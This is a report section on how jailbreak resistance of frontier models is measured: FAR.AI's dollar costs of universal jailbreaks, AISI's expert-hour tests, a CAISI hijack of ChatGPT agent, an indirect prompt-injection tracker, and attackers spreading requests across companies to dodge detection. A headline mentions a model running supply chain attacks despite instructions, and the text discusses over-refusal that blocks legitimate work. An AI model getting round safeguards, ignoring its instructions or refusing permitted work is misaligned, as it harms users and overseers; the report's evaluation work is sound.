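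The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts a cyber jailbreak of Grok at $24, while the stricter estimate for the same domain is $206. All the figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. Changing the assumptions changed the prices but never the order of the models.

The $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

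3 / 1,000 = 0.3%, or one in 333

An attacker would then have to test about 333 combinations to find one that works. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 combinations without success, the limit would have roughly doubled, even though the models were no stronger. The limit is the same for both models, so it does not show which is harder to jailbreak.

### The result in biology

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. None of the expert's combinations worked as one on Grok 4.5 either, though ten had worked on Grok 4.3. If these results are right, the companies with weaker safeguards have at least protected the domain that worries safety researchers most.

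But the automatic graders were least reliable in biology. When Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% it needed to count. Ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did pass, so the errors can't be spread that evenly, but some biological jailbreaks may well have gone uncounted.

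False alarms were much rarer. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. These attacks can be particularly effective against well-protected models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

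On 3 August, three weeks after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had made the model help with cyberattacks. OpenAI itself had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers throughout the chain. FAR.AI tested only whether a model answered in a chat. It did not give the models tools or let them carry out long tasks, both of which are important in cyberattacks.

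The prices cover only the use of the model, not the accounts an attacker would lose or the effects of offline monitoring and any patch that follows a bounty report. Repeating the random search on Grok would take about 16 combinations on average (1,000 / 63). Screening those in all five domains would take about 640 harmful requests (16 × 40), so a company that reviewed its traffic would have hundreds of chances to notice the attack. The leaderboard does not show whether SpaceXAI or Google would notice it.

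The test also doesn't measure false positives. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect result. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions to the model and had just made its cyber filters stricter.

The team also did not check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic defends its weapons filters partly on the grounds that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research which found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, attackers who get past the filters will increasingly get answers as good as those of an unprotected model.

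FAR.AI has a professional interest in the subject because it tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. A developer that has already fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI's red team found would have an advantage when FAR.AI ranks that developer's next model. This would make the model's protection look somewhat more general than it is, but it would not explain why publicly known techniques worked so often on Grok and Gemini.

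### How long experts need

AISI measures safeguards by the time its experts need to defeat them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Answers obtained with the jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which is further evidence against relying on jailbreaks to make answers less accurate.

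An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked one system's answers about biological misuse. Getting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The figure compares just two systems, which AISI does not name. AISI also found very large differences between systems released at about the same time, so part of the 40-fold gap may reflect differences between companies.

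Protection varies just as much within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build their extra filters for one subject, which leaves other subjects protected by little more than refusal training. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

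A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a company's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving their layered filters for about a year by the time of the tests.

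In 2026 AISI's experts developed a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's updates may have worked, or AISI's jailbreak may have used something that FAR.AI's toolkit lacked. Either way, the $14,200 limit is weak evidence of what a skilled person can do, because six hours of expert work costs less than that unless the expert charges more than about $2,300 an hour.

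The American institute, CAISI, has published less about misuse safeguards. Its best-documented finding concerns an attack on the user of an AI product. In July 2025, it found two software flaws in ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because OpenAI's other protections would block them.

Its testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. This let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time, a danger that testing each flaw separately would have missed.

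### Tests of newer models

The July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. None of the publications AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 includes a test of these models' misuse safeguards. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but with its cyber filters switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). That test therefore measured what the model does without those filters.

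In December the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers several newer models. Gemini 4 Argon did best against attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% against an open-weight Nvidia model.

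We cannot tell from this result whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gray Swan tested attacks by outsiders on a user's AI system, while FAR.AI tested attacks by the user. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and the attacker Anthropic worries about most has months to keep trying.

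### Attackers who switch companies

If one company's model refuses, an attacker can try another's. If all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard could help him equally well, a jailbreak would cost about $58, the price for Grok, and making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Fable 5's level, he would pay about $278 for Gemini. The price would rise above $14,200 only after Google improved its safeguards too.

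The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including combat operations and weapons engineering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the group reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. The militants evidently had alternatives to any one model, though these findings don't establish that refusals made them switch.

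Switching models helps less when one model is much more capable than the rest. In December 2026 AISI reported a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI ran the models without their public safeguards. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI intended.

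An attacker who wants that ability cannot get it from an easily jailbroken older model, so they have to defeat OpenAI's safeguards or wait until a less protected model has it. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders can repair their systems and governments can prepare.

Open-weight models are now less far behind closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

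Switching also makes attackers harder to detect. In the earlier example of weak signals, each suspicious request doubled the odds that an account belonged to an attacker, so twenty raised them from 1 in 100,000 to about 10 to 1. If the attacker sends five to each of four companies, each company sees odds of only

2⁵ / 100,000 = 32 in 100,000

and has no reason to act. The four would have to combine what they know to recognise him. A ban has the same limitation, because one company's threat intelligence protects only its own customers unless it warns the others.

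In August 2026, RAND (2026) described current safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks as fragmented and not designed to work together. Two of the nine measures it recommends are monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. RAND says no single company, agency or country can build the necessary infrastructure, and warns that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

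### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discoverable combination of the listed techniques can reliably get it to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard covers only attacks that companies can stop with publicly described defences, which several of them already use.

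Meeting the standard does not make a model secure, since an adaptive attack could still succeed even if the company stops every listed technique. Failing it is more informative, because it means the company has not fixed a weakness that its competitors know how to fix. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard on the July results.

To help companies pass its tests, FAR.AI recommends screening requests, answers and the model's reasoning, and training models to prioritize the company's instructions over a user's attempts to override them. It also recommends testing jailbreak techniques in combination, because they are often more effective together. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

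Google's objection that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix is weaker against this standard, which covers only attacks that other companies already know how to stop. But FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year to develop, so a company that starts now may need time to catch up.

The standard would be more useful with a limit on false positives. Without one, a company can pass by blocking large amounts of legitimate work, which gives the affected users a reason to move to a less protected model.

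### Voluntary tests and official guidance

OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) as voluntary. AISI's published five-step process for evaluating safeguards is likewise a set of recommendations.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. AISI counts expert hours, FAR.AI estimates a dollar figure and F5 gives a score, so a company can choose the result that makes it look best.

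FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems. They could then reject models that are vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks, which would give companies that want government business a financial reason to fix those vulnerabilities. Governments could also use the results to decide which models and subjects their own testers should examine first.
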